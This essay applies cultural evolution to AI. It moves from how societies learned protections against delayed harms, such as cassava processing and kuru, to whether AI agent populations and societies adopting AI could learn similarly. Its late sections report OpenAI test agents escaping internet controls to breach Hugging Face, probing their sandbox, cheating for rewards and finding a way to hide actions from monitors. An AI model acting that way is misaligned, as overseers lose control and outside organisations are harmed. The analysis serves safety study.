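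If the practice has no immediate benefit, a smaller harm means that learners must copy older people. With a cost of 2, a harm of 20 requires v above 0.1, so learners must copy people older than 33. A harm of 4 requires v above 0.5, so they must copy people older than 45. A harm of less than 2 would be smaller than the cost of avoiding it, so copying even the oldest people would not spread the practice. The harm must also be common enough to notice. If it affected 30 per cent of careless cooks, a single large village might have enough elders for people to see the difference, but at 3 per cent it would not.

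For rarer harms, the evidence exists only across many communities. At a rate of 3 per cent, twenty villages with 30 careless cooks each would have about 18 cases. A researcher could detect the harm by comparing them with twenty careful villages, but someone who knew only her own village would probably see one case or none. If villages with fewer sick people gradually replaced or influenced the others, soaking the roots could spread without anyone counting the cases. At the rates from New Guinea, this would take many centuries, and it could begin only if some villages already soaked their roots for another reason.

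## What the cases share and where they differ

Most of the protective practices in the seven cases had another reason behind them, usually one that people could taste, feel or see. The table compares the cases. Its column on separate groups gives the number of populations involved, which may be much larger than the number that found an answer independently.

| Case | Delay before the harm | Immediate cue | Who bears the harm | Time available | Separate groups | Most likely source of protection | Outcome |
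| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cassava, Amazonia | Years or decades | Bitterness, acute sickness, taste of the bread | The cook's household | Up to 10,000 years | Many, often in contact | Taste, storage and fear of acute sickness, with help from fish | No sign of chronic poisoning |
| Cassava, Africa | Weeks | Bitterness and same-day sickness, which can stop too soon | Mostly women and children | A few hundred years | Many | Thorough processing, and protein in the diet | Often protected, but not in drought, war or a trade boom |
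| Maize | Months | None for the vitamin, but lime makes better dough | Poor families who eat little else | Thousands of years in Mesoamerica, about 400 in Europe | Many, often in contact | Everyday benefits of lime; later, added niacin | Protection in Mesoamerica, pellagra in Europe and the American South |
| Pregnancy taboos, Yasawa | Hours for the mother, perhaps months for the child | Fish poisoning in adults | Mother and child | Unknown, but over 70 years | Few, all Fijian | Known danger to adults, extended to babies | Taboos kept, probably with fewer poisonings |
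| Incest | From birth to years later | Lack of desire for childhood companions | The children | All of human history | All known societies | Inherited aversion, reinforced by taboo | Sibling marriage rare, cousin marriage common |
| Kuru | 12 years on average | None | Mostly women and children | 10 to 30 years in most South Fore villages | About nine | Neighbours' idea of contagion; a government ban | Custom failed the South Fore |
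| Bloodletting | Hours to weeks | Pallor and calm, which misled doctors | Patients, not doctors | Over 2,000 years | 15 of 60 sampled regions | Uncertain, though counting patients helped | Harm lasted into the nineteenth century |

### Conditions for protection

Of everything in the table, an immediate cue that steers people toward safer behaviour is the most consistently associated with protection. The cue isn't necessary, because several of the Fore's neighbours apparently protected themselves from kuru with only a roughly correct idea about contagion. It also isn't always enough, because during droughts in Mozambique people could stop getting acutely sick while their flour still held enough cyanide to cause konzo.

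Long experience mattered less than one might expect. Amazonians had far longer than Africans to learn about cassava, which fits the idea that many generations help. But people failed to correct bloodletting in two thousand years, and the Fore's neighbours needed only a few decades. Many generations seem necessary only where a protective practice has to spread through deaths and failed communities, without anyone working out what is wrong.

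A stable environment seems necessary for keeping a protection that people do not fully understand, though it does not correct bad practices. Drought made the usual cassava recipe unsafe in Mozambique, and a new road gave women in Bandundu a reason to shorten theirs. Bas-Zaire is a partial exception, since people there sold cassava to the same city for decades without taking shortcuts.

People can learn from a comparison only if some of them do things differently. European maize eaters had no healthy neighbours who used lime, and doctors had hardly any patients they had not bled. Differences between groups therefore seem necessary for learning from results, though not for an inherited aversion to incest. They are not sufficient, because the South Fore did not follow the example of neighbouring peoples who refused to eat kuru victims.

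People can learn from a failure only if some of them survive it. This cannot be tested with the seven cases, because every population in the table survived, and a people wiped out by a slow poison would have left no tradition to study. Seeing victims seems to help people learn, judging by where villagers adopted the flour-wetting method against konzo, though Cava was an exception.

Faithful copying helps preserve both good and bad practices. People in Bas-Zaire kept cassava safe by soaking it for a fixed number of nights, while doctors loyal to Galen kept bleeding patients. Copying seems necessary for keeping a step that nobody could easily rediscover, but it doesn't help people judge which steps are worth keeping.

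People old enough to show a practice's harm matter only when learners judge the practice by its results. Yasawa's "wise women" fit this condition, but the village of Bukama kept nearly the same taboos without consulting them. Elders could even have misled the Fore. The healthy older women who had eaten at funerals were unusually likely to carry resistant genes, so a girl who copied them would have taken up a custom that might kill her. Old people can also help by remembering. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* retells Henrich's story of a severe drought in which only Paralji, the oldest man in an Australian Aboriginal group, knew where his own elders had said to find the last waterholes.

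In none of the seven cases did people clearly develop a protection against a delayed harm without either a cue or reasoning. The closest cases are the Yasawan taboos on shark and turtle, and whatever part of the Tukanoans' two-day wait is not explained by taste. The conditions other than a cue therefore explain how people keep a protection more convincingly than how they first acquire one.

### The practices nobody counts

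Seven well-known cases are a poor sample of traditions. Writers on cultural evolution tend to choose practices that proved useful, because a useful practice that nobody understands makes a good story. Slate Star Codex calls the sections on divination, cassava and shark taboos the best in Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success*, and all three describe traditions that turned out to be right.

In the divination example, the Naskapi, caribou hunters in Labrador, heated a caribou's shoulder blade over coals and read the cracks as a map of where to hunt. Henrich argues that this made their choices roughly random, so caribou could not learn to avoid the places where hunters had done well before. He may be right, but citing the Naskapi without the Fore makes divination look wise. The Fore cooked a possum to divine who was a sorcerer, and this could get an innocent man killed.

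Henrich's second example of divination is stronger because it includes groups that lack the practice. The Kantu of Borneo choose their garden sites partly by watching birds, which keeps them from all planting where last year's harvest was good and so spreads the risk of flooding. This kind of divination is common among the region's rice growers but missing or rudimentary among foragers and irrigation farmers, who would gain less from it.

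Some of the research on the seven cases also recorded mistakes. The Yasawan study, for example, included taboos on octopus and freshwater eel that appear needless. In a larger-scale study cited in *Neighbours and relatives* (Bromham and Yaxley 2023), Wormley and Cohen found no correlation between food taboos and the prevalence of infectious disease. This leaves open whether taboos protect people from poisons.

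Selection can also work in the other direction. Kuru and konzo became famous because doctors had patients to study. If a tradition completely prevents a disease, there are no such patients, and researchers may never think to ask what the tradition does.

### Spices and food poisoning

Spices offer a fairer test, because researchers can compare whole cuisines, including bland ones. Billing and Sherman proposed in *Antimicrobial functions of spices* (1998) that spices protect people in hot countries from food poisoning by killing microbes or slowing their growth. They analysed 4,578 meat recipes from 93 traditional cookbooks covering 36 countries. Spice use rose with temperature across the countries. Indian recipes used 9.3 spices on average, and Norwegian recipes used 1.6. All 30 spices with laboratory test results inhibited at least a quarter of the bacterial species they were tested on.

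One suggestion is that some families first used spices for the flavour, then fell ill less often and raised more healthy children, while neighbours copied them. Food poisoning usually strikes within hours or days, so it should be an easier problem for cultural evolution than konzo or kuru.

The weakness was that Billing and Sherman treated the 36 countries as independent. Francis Galton had warned in 1889 that customs in different societies might be "duplicate copies of the same original". Bromham and Yaxley illustrate the problem by noting that countries with more Nobel prizes also have more IKEA stores, because both are concentrated in northern Europe.

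Bromham, Skeels and colleagues (2021), in *There is little evidence that spicy food in hot countries is an adaptation*, returned to the question with 33,750 recipes from 70 cuisines. Once they allowed for the similarity expected between cuisines that are close together or share ancestry, temperature did not help predict spice use. Distance and relatedness alone explained over half the variation.

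Spicier food was still associated with higher rates of foodborne illness after this correction. But according to *Why do hot countries have spicy food?*, an account of the same study, spicier food is also associated with more deaths in car accidents. Poorer countries tend to have spicier food and worse health of many kinds, and income per person predicted spice use better than foodborne illness did. Two narrower predictions also failed. Cuisines from places with more infection did not use more vinegar or alcohol, which also kill microbes, and the level of foodborne illness was unrelated to how spicy the meat dishes were.

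Defenders of the spice hypothesis still have some replies. The study counted kinds of spice, and *Neighbours and relatives* acknowledges that a lot of chilli might protect better than small amounts of many spices. If spices prevent food poisoning, they should lower the illness rates that researchers measure, which would hide part of the connection between illness and spice use. And if people copied spicy cooking from their neighbours because it kept them well, correcting for similarity between neighbours would remove some of the real effect along with the false one. The new analysis takes away the main evidence that hot countries have spicy food because spices prevent food poisoning, though it does not prove that spices offer no protection.

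*No evidence that spice consumption is a cancer prevention mechanism* (Dujon, Tasiemski and colleagues, 2022) later examined a slower harm, comparing spice use in 36 countries with rates of 12 cancers of the mouth, throat and digestive organs. After adjustment for alcohol, tobacco and level of development, only pancreatic cancer was less common where meat recipes used more spices, by 0.3 to 0.4 cases per 100,000 people for each extra spice. This is weak evidence, because 12 independent tests at the usual 5 per cent standard have a 46 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. Dujon and colleagues also suggest exploring heart disease, obesity and diabetes, but each additional illness tested raises the chance of finding one that is rarer where people eat more spices only by coincidence.

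### How far survival is evidence of protection

As an invented example, suppose a region has 100 puzzling food practices, 10 of which protect people from a delayed harm. In each generation, people abandon 5 per cent of the useless practices and 4 per cent of the protective ones. The rates are close because a delayed harm only slightly influences what people copy. After 20 generations, about 4.4 protective practices and 32.3 useless ones remain, so the protective share has risen from 10 to 12 per cent.

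Bayes' theorem gives the same answer in a more general form:

odds after = odds before × (chance of surviving if protective ÷ chance of surviving if useless)

Here the odds start at 10 to 90, or 0.111. The chances of surviving are 0.442 and 0.358, a ratio of 1.23. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives 0.137, a probability of 12 per cent. The table compares this with two other kinds of practice that also start from 10 per cent.

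| Kind of practice | Abandoned per generation if useless against the harm | Abandoned per generation if protective | Chance it protects, after 20 generations | Chance it protects, after 100 generations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late harm, no everyday benefit | 5% | 4% | 12% | 24% |
| Harm that people notice quickly | 5% | 1% | 20% | 87% |
| Late harm, but the food also tastes better | 1% | 0.8% | 10% | 12% |

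A practice's long survival is strong evidence of protection only in the second row, where people can tell that the practice works. In the third row it is almost no evidence, because people would have kept the practice for its taste anyway. The good taste is not evidence against a hidden protection either.

In most of these examples, the assumed share of puzzling practices that are protective matters more than how long a practice has survived, and nobody has counted enough traditions to know what that share is. If it were 30 per cent, the figures in the first row would be 35 and 55 per cent.

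Evidence from several peoples adds up if they are independent. Five unrelated peoples who each keep a practice for 20 generations provide as much evidence as one people who keep it for 100. If the five are neighbours who learned it from one another, they may provide little more evidence than one of them would alone. Any peoples who dropped the practice count as evidence against it.

Slate Star Codex favours deferring to tradition. It summarises Henrich's lesson as "for basically all of history, using reason would get you killed", since people who dropped a step they could not explain might learn of their mistake twenty years too late. This argument can hold even if traditions are usually wrong. If a step lowers wellbeing by 2 points but might prevent a loss of 20, it is worth keeping whenever the chance that it prevents the loss is above 10 per cent. A step with a 12 per cent chance is therefore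 worth keeping, although it is probably useless.

If the practice itself also has a 5 per cent chance of causing a loss of 20, its expected benefit falls from 2.4 to 1.4, which is too little to justify following it. A rule of deferring to established practice would have protected families who ate cassava, but it would also have kept doctors bleeding their patients and pregnant women avoiding eggs and meat.

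The alternative is to look first for an immediate benefit that explains why people kept the practice. This fits the seven cases better, because most of the practices that protected people had such a benefit. If a careful search finds none, and unrelated peoples have kept a tedious but harmless step for a very long time, deferring to tradition becomes more reasonable.

Identifying a step's everyday benefit also helps predict when people will lose a protection they don't know they have, because they are likely to drop the step once they can get the same benefit more easily. Europeans, who had mills, never took up lime for maize. Anyone who replaces a traditional step with something quicker should find out what else the old step did, even if everyone can explain why they liked it.

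## Whether populations of AI systems meet these conditions

AI systems also learn from one another. A language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on a very large collection of writing, and an AI agent is a language model set up to take actions, such as searching websites or editing files. Agents read what earlier agents wrote, developers train new models partly on the output of old ones, and users copy set-ups that work for other people. If some of these systems caused harm that appeared late and nobody could trace, a population of them might learn to avoid it, as some human populations seem to have done.

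### Whether reality corrects goals as it corrects beliefs

The possibility matters because of a dispute over what experience can teach an AI. Soares (2022) argues in *A central AI alignment problem* that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour will. His reason is that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, so capable systems end up reasoning in similar ways, but nothing comparable pulls their goals towards what people want. He compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it did so through hunger and sexual desire. Once people understood enough, they invented condoms, which let them satisfy sexual desire without having children.

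Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same argument in a passage that Byrnes quotes in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate. Yudkowsky writes that "reality hits back" when someone holds a wrong belief. An agent that expects a bridge to hold can learn from seeing it fall, but an agent with the wrong goal has nothing to learn from if its actions happened to satisfy its trainers in every test. In the terms of the seven cases, a wrong goal may lack the immediate cue that often comes with a false belief.

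Some researchers conclude instead that good behaviour will carry over further than ability. People usually find it easier to say what they want than to bring it about. Byrnes, for example, doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he knows he is against making one. An AI could learn that preference from people long before it could act on it. But Byrnes doubts the preference would last once the AI discovered options nobody had considered when training it.

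Another objection is that reality can be slow to correct false beliefs too. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern imagines running a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. The owner gets a single yes or no about billions of decisions made over many years. An AI whose task lasted that long would have the same trouble telling which of its decisions were good, so its abilities might not improve as reliably as Soares expects.

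Selection over many systems could favour good decisions even when no single system gets feedback on them. If enough companies act in different ways, good decisions will on average be more common among the survivors, even if no owner knows why. This is slow and expensive. Suppose half of all companies fail, and one decision cuts that to 49 per cent. Detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard would take about 39,000 companies that make the decision and 39,000 that don't. AI developers could run that many copies of an agent side by side, but this would only reduce the effect of luck, and they would still have to wait ten years for a result that takes ten years to appear.

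Gwern doubts that cultures learned much in this way, because they seldom die out and their survival has little to do with most of their practices. He also points out that selection needs reliable copying, and a successful company cannot produce another just like itself. Software can be copied exactly, so AI systems meet this requirement better than companies or villages do.

But selection corrects only what the people selecting respond to. If customers keep the agents that earn them the most money, agents will get better at earning money, but a goal that leads an agent to harm strangers, or to harm the customer ten years later, can stay in the population. The reply is therefore a better argument that agents' abilities will improve than that their goals will.

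### What human culture implies for AI

Soares expects a "sharp left turn", in which AI systems' abilities extend far beyond their training but their good behaviour does not. Part of the dispute over this prediction is about why humans surpassed other animals so quickly by evolutionary standards.

Quintin Pope attributes humanity's jump in capability to culture. In most animals, he argues, what an individual learned was lost when it died, and only genes carried information forward. By his rough count, a human brain updates about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation. If people passed on even one ten-thousandth of what they learned, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. Each new AI model already learns from a huge store of human knowledge, so AI developers are not wasting anything on that scale. Pope therefore sees no reason in human history to expect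 a similar jump in AI.

Critics reply that animals could already pass on what they learned, since young animals imitate their parents and beavers leave dams behind. If passing on more had been so valuable, the ability to do it would probably have evolved earlier. Perhaps culture mattered because it began a new search, separate from biological evolution, that led to fire, language and the division of labour. Nobody knows enough about how that search began to rule out something similar among AI systems.

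A small change in the accuracy of copying could also have a large effect. In an example from *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a learner's chance of copying a skill correctly rises from 90 to 95 per cent. The skill then passes through about 20 learners on average, instead of ten, before someone gets it wrong.

Byrnes objects that Pope explains how people transmit ideas but not how they select good ones and build on them. Bloodletting supports his objection, because European doctors passed the practice on very well for two thousand years. Byrnes thinks people select ideas partly by experiment and partly by judging whether they make sense. Evolution can't make such judgments, so he thinks evolution works only on problems that allow an extraordinary amount of trial and error. A population of AI systems would also need more than good copying to find protections against delayed, invisible harms.

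### What would play each part

The parts of cultural evolution have fairly clear counterparts among AI systems. In the table, "prompt" means the instructions someone gives a model, and "benchmark" means a standard test.

| Part | Among cassava cooks | Among AI systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variants | Recipes with and without a step | Models, prompts and agent set-ups |
| Copying | Daughters learn from mothers and neighbours | Models train on earlier outputs, agents share skills and memories, users copy set-ups that work |
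| Selection | Taste, illness and reputation | Benchmarks, users' choices and developers' decisions |
| Generation | About 25 years | An hour or so for some agents, months for a model |

The last row has two figures because practices can outlast the systems that use them. An agent may leave notes for its successors, and a user may keep the same prompt after changing models.

### Agents that copied one another on a wiki

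In May and June 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing found they could edit some small German wikis. The agents had to look up statistics to answer a series of timed questions, and they used the wikis to leave each other questions and answers. Most agents lasted an hour or two and remembered nothing afterwards. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) analysed 5,929 edits made under 1,201 usernames.

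Agents chose where to write, what to call themselves and how to phrase their notes largely by copying what they could see. If a fifth of the last 100 edits were to one page, agents picked that page about a fifth of the time. How visible a page was at that moment mattered much more than how many agents had already used it. Only 6 per cent of the parts that agents combined into usernames were new.

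Copying practices in proportion to how common they are is weaker than conformist transmission. It leaves each practice's share unchanged on average, so it neither removes nor favours a harmful practice.

The agents also had habits of their own. An agent that saw only the lower-case word "confirmed" on a page still wrote it in capitals 14 per cent of the time. For two competing forms, A and B, the researchers used the formula

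P = a + (1 − a − b)ρ

Here P is the chance that an agent writes form A, and ρ is the share of A among the examples it can see. The chance of writing A after seeing only B is a, and the chance of writing B after seeing only A is b. This model has the same form as the one for retold headache stories, and the share of A settles at a / (a + b).

For habits such as capital letters, a and b added up to 0.28 on average. If each generation copied only the one before, about 4 per cent of the difference between the starting share and the final one would remain after ten generations. For terms the agents had coined on the wiki, the sum was 0.09, and 39 per cent would remain. So whoever writes first has a lasting influence on new conventions, but agents return to old habits without being prompted. Agents might likewise gradually stop following a note that told them to take a tedious precaution, if the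 underlying model tended to skip such steps.

The study did not test whether agents copied better answers more often than worse ones. Usernames and capital letters hardly affect success, so one would expect agents to copy them without regard to results.

### Groups that settle against their own preference

In a laboratory experiment, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, found a stronger pull towards the majority. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, typically in groups of 50 agents. At each step, one agent saw a list of the others' opinions and had to choose one to support. Its chance of choosing opinion A closely followed

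P = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

In this formula, m runs from −1, when everyone supports B, to 1, when everyone supports A. β is the strength of conformity, and h is the model's own leaning towards A. The function tanh produces an S-shaped curve.

In an example with invented values, β is 2 and h is 0.1. An agent then chooses A 60 per cent of the time if the others are evenly split, but only 6 per cent of the time if 90 per cent of them support B. A large group that starts with 90 per cent supporting B settles with between 3 and 4 per cent choosing A, although every member leans slightly towards A. If h is 0.3 instead, an agent in an evenly split group chooses A 77 per cent of the time, and that preference is strong enough for the group to return to A.

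For the model Gemma 3 27B, more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs fell in the range where a group could stay with the opinion it leaned against. The figure was about 60 per cent for the version of Gemini tested and 30 per cent for the version of ChatGPT. In one demonstration, the researchers took a group of 50 agents and added 35 more that never changed their opinion. The group switched sides and did not switch back after the researchers removed the 35.

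The researchers call this misalignment, but they measured it against each group's own leaning, and the opinions included cats versus dogs. The agents also had only other agents' opinions to guide them, which probably made them conform more than they would if they could see results. Such conformity would preserve a protective practice once most agents had it, but would make it very hard for a few agents to introduce one.

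### Users who copy better-paid set-ups

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write strategies for three games, with instructions to be either selfish or concerned for the group. They then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and one of these two attitudes. After each generation of games, every user compared payoffs with another user chosen at random and was more likely to copy the other user's choices if the other user had earned more. The table shows the averages at the end of 100 runs of 2,000 generations. Welfare ranges from 0 per cent (the worst possible total payoff) to 100 per cent (the best).

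| Game | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paying for a public good | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Copying was only slightly biased towards users with higher payoffs. If another user's payoff was higher by a tenth of the full range, a user had a 52.5 per cent chance of copying them, compared with 50 per cent if their payoffs were equal. Over many generations, this bias was enough for selfish set-ups to take over in the large groups.

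Users compared payoffs only after each 20-round game had ended, so the payoffs already included all the damage from overharvesting. The harm was therefore not delayed in the sense that matters here. Selfish set-ups still won, because an agent that took a double harvest kept all the extra, while the loss from a smaller stock fell on all 64 members of the group. Seeing the whole harm does not help if the people choosing what to copy do not bear it. In groups of four, each agent bore more of the damage it did, and groups made up entirely of cooperative agents formed more often and did well.

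*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a delay. Its agents shared a fishery for up to 50 rounds and could see how well others were doing, so an agent that overfished could look successful until the stock collapsed. Groups that could neither learn from one another's results nor vote on a common rule lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Groups that could only learn from results lasted slightly longer, at 17.6 rounds, while groups that could only vote lasted 27.1. The researchers suggest that agents sometimes imitated short-term winners. Even in this study, the agents could see the stock shrinking, and the collapse hit everyone at once.

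None of these four studies includes a harm that appears only after others have copied the practice and that no agent can easily trace. An experiment could add one by giving agents a shortcut that speeds up each task but slowly corrupts their shared files. Some groups could choose which agents to copy based on their results after ten tasks, and others after a thousand. If copying based on results can guard against delayed harms, the shortcut should spread in the first groups and disappear from the second.

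### How AI systems compare with villages

AI systems can go through many more generations than people in the same time. In the earlier example, a practice that learners chose 51.5 per cent of the time needed about 306 generations to spread, which is 7,700 years for people but would be 13 days for agents that lasted an hour each. But short generations also make a given delay harder to deal with. Kuru's average delay of 12 years was about half a human generation. A harm that took a month to appear would come after 720 generations of hour-long agents, and by then the practice behind it could have spread to all of them. The agents on the wiki had no elders to learn from, because none lasted long enough to show a late effect.

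A developer can copy a model or a prompt without error, which no cook could do when passing on a method, so a protective step need not disappear because learners forget it. Someone can still remove it on purpose. If a line in a prompt slows an agent and nobody remembers its purpose, cutting it is as tempting as skipping a two-day wait. Exact copying also preserves any faults in the model or prompt.

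Large numbers of agents may provide less variety than they seem to, because many run on the same few models. If n agents have failures with a correlation of r, they tell an observer about as much about the average failure rate as this many independent agents:

n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

If the correlation between agents is only 0.1, 1,000 agents provide about as much information as ten independent ones. A fault that every copy of a model shares is even harder to find by comparison, just as European maize eaters had no healthy neighbours who treated their maize with lime to compare themselves with. Developers can create differences deliberately, but these shrink again if users all switch to the best-performing model.

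The environment changes quickly too. The fishery study and the study of selfish set-ups appeared at the same conference in May 2026, but the first used GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 and the second used the newer GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. A precaution that suits one model may be useless or insufficient for its successor, much as the usual cassava recipe was not enough in a drought. Agents can also change their own surroundings by finding new things to do, which is partly why Byrnes expects surprises.

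Some kinds of mistake give plenty of immediate cues, as when a program fails its test or a proof-checker rejects a step. Byrnes points out that there is no such check for law, military strategy or running a business. If a bad goal has a visible sign, training might remove the sign and leave the goal, much as boiling can make a cassava root less bitter without making it safe. Soares expects AI systems to do increasingly well on tests of good behaviour before the dangerous change, and thinks this will create a false sense of security.

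Most selection of AI systems is based on short-run results. A benchmark takes hours or days, and a user can tell within minutes whether an agent has finished a task. In the earlier model's terms, people choose what to copy when v, the share of the harm already visible, is close to zero. AI systems are probably worse placed in this respect than villages where girls could learn from old women.

### What simulation, logs and replay could add

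Developers also have tools that no village had, and these could matter more than all the differences above. A Fore woman with kuru could not have worked out which funeral had infected her. The wiki record stored every edit along with the pages visible at the time, so researchers could compare what each agent wrote with what it might have read. When the page and the recent edits favoured different wordings, agents followed the page 72 per cent of the time. The record doesn't show what each agent read, but it makes causes much easier to trace than memories of old funerals do.

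Researchers can learn more through replay, by restarting the same population with one thing changed. In the conformity experiment, they ran groups of the same model 25 times from each of seven starting points. This showed that the initial majority had decided the outcome, which nobody could learn from a single village's history. A cook could not make such a comparison without living the same ten years twice, with and without the soak.

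Simulation can also shorten some delays. The 2,000 generations in the study of selfish set-ups would take people 50,000 years, and the researchers ran them 100 times. They also had each model write its strategy as a program, which a developer could read and reject before anyone used it.

These methods work best on harms that happen inside the computer. The builders of the shared-resource game knew that overharvesting would reduce the stock because they had written that rule. A simulation of Bandundu that left out cyanide would have shown short soaking to be a harmless way to earn more money. If an AI's advice slowly damages its users' health or judgment, researchers can't speed up that damage to detect it sooner. Byrnes supports testing systems before release but doubts that this can give much confidence about what they will do after years of learning.

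Logs also help only if someone keeps them. The wiki's moderator deleted almost all the agents' pages, typically about 15 days after they appeared. The full record became public only because four independent researchers and the wiki's operator recovered it from the server.

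## Whether societies could learn this way during the AI transition

People who adopt AI also learn from one another. A hospital buys a system that another hospital recommends, and a student picks up a classmate's way of using a chatbot. People could learn safe habits by trial and imitation if the harm from bad habits appeared soon enough. Some failures become apparent within days, as when AI agents broke into a company's computers in July 2026. Other possible harms, such as the loss of a skill, build up over months or years without any event that people would report.

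### A break-in and what followed

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main intrusion began on 11 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and paused part of the training of its latest models. By late August it also required automatic monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they used tools in training or tests. It estimates that this monitoring would have alerted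 its security team more than a day before the break-in.

There had been earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but that on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. Before the break-in, agents had also increasingly probed the limits of their surroundings during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and some had earned rewards for answers they got by cheating. The training rewarded visible success, so it may have strengthened a habit whose harm appeared only later.

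OpenAI had to pause training again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* calls it the second pause in three months. It lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026) describes how, shortly before the pause, the company had disclosed six more incidents and begun a new process for reporting problems internally. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses, including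 one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI reacted quickly, but closing one gap did not prevent the next incident.

Other organisations learned from the episode. Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that several American banks restricted what their agents could reach and how long they could run, although no bank had been affected. The banks also set up teams to study how OpenAI's models had got past restrictions and whether their own systems had similar weaknesses.

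Anthropic, a rival developer, has put off pre-training its next model until at least January 2027, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no safety incident had caused the delay. If so, the company acted on a harm it expected. The theories of blind learning don't require anyone to do this. But Anthropic had by then disclosed that its own models had hacked real systems during tests, so it had some relevant experience when it made the decision.

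### Harms that build up slowly

The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had begun using AI to point out possible growths. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before it arrived and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months after.

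The study found a drop in adenoma detection, but it had no comparison group, so different patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the drop. The change would also have been hard for any one doctor to notice. On average, the 19 doctors went from finding adenomas in about 12 of 42 patients to finding them in about 8 of 34, a difference any of them could have put down to luck.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, gives firmer evidence of a related effect. Students who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more of the practice problems than students who practised without one, but scored 17 per cent lower in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the loss. The exam came straight after the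 practice, so the trial doesn't show how long the loss lasts.

Evidence that AI narrows variety comes from both measurement and theory. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that readers preferred short stories whose writers had received ideas from an AI, but that those stories were more alike. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, use a simulation to study the effects of such a loss over many rounds of learning.

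In their model, each learner copies the most skilled person around, whose skill is z. Most learners fall short by roughly α, but results vary by an amount that depends on β, and a few learners surpass their model. Using AI lowers both α and β, so people make smaller mistakes but also fewer lucky discoveries. In a group of N learners who all use AI in the same way, the expected results are

average skill = z − α + 0.58β

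best skill = z − α + β(ln N + 0.58)

The table uses 1,000 learners and invented starting values of 5 for α and 1 for β. The reductions come from one of Zhong and colleagues' examples.

| Use of AI | α | β | Average learner, compared with z | Best learner, compared with z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5 | 1 | −4.4 | +2.5 |
| For suggestions | 4 | 0.95 | −3.5 | +3.1 |
| To do most of the work | 2.5 | 0.5 | −2.2 | +1.2 |

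Heavy users do better on average than the people around them, so anyone who copies success will tend to become a heavy user. But each generation learns from the best person in the previous one, and a population of heavy users advances by 1.2 per generation instead of 3.1. Copying elders would not help, because everyone in the population learns from the same best person and shares the loss. Someone would have to compare separate populations to see the loss.

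In the simulations, heavy use took over whenever anyone could copy anyone. Lighter use spread only when people learned mostly within their own group. In one set of runs, more than nine in ten contacts had to be within the group. Zhong and colleagues concede that the model lacks strong empirical support. Much also depends on how much variety heavy use removes. If it cut β by a fifth instead of half, the last figure in the table would be +3.5 and heavy use would be better for everyone.

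The claim that humans could gradually lose influence, even if no AI rebels, so far rests on argument. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reason that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI does more of that work, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Each replacement may look sensible to whoever makes it, since anyone who refuses will fall behind competitors. The changes also reinforce one another, for example when companies that need few workers use their wealth to influence the law.

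The argument is weakest on how much influence people would keep through votes, ownership and law if nobody needed their labour. Pensioners have considerable political power even though they do little paid work. However, they live in societies that still depend on other people's work, so their example doesn't show what would happen if no one's work were needed.

### Few developers, fast changes and no elders

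Widespread use of chatbots began in late 2022, so hardly anyone has relied on one for more than four years, and beginners have no long-term users whose experience could show them a delayed harm. The experienced doctors and programmers they copy mostly trained without AI and took it up only recently. Beginners can copy how these experts work now without acquiring the skills that make it safe to work that way.

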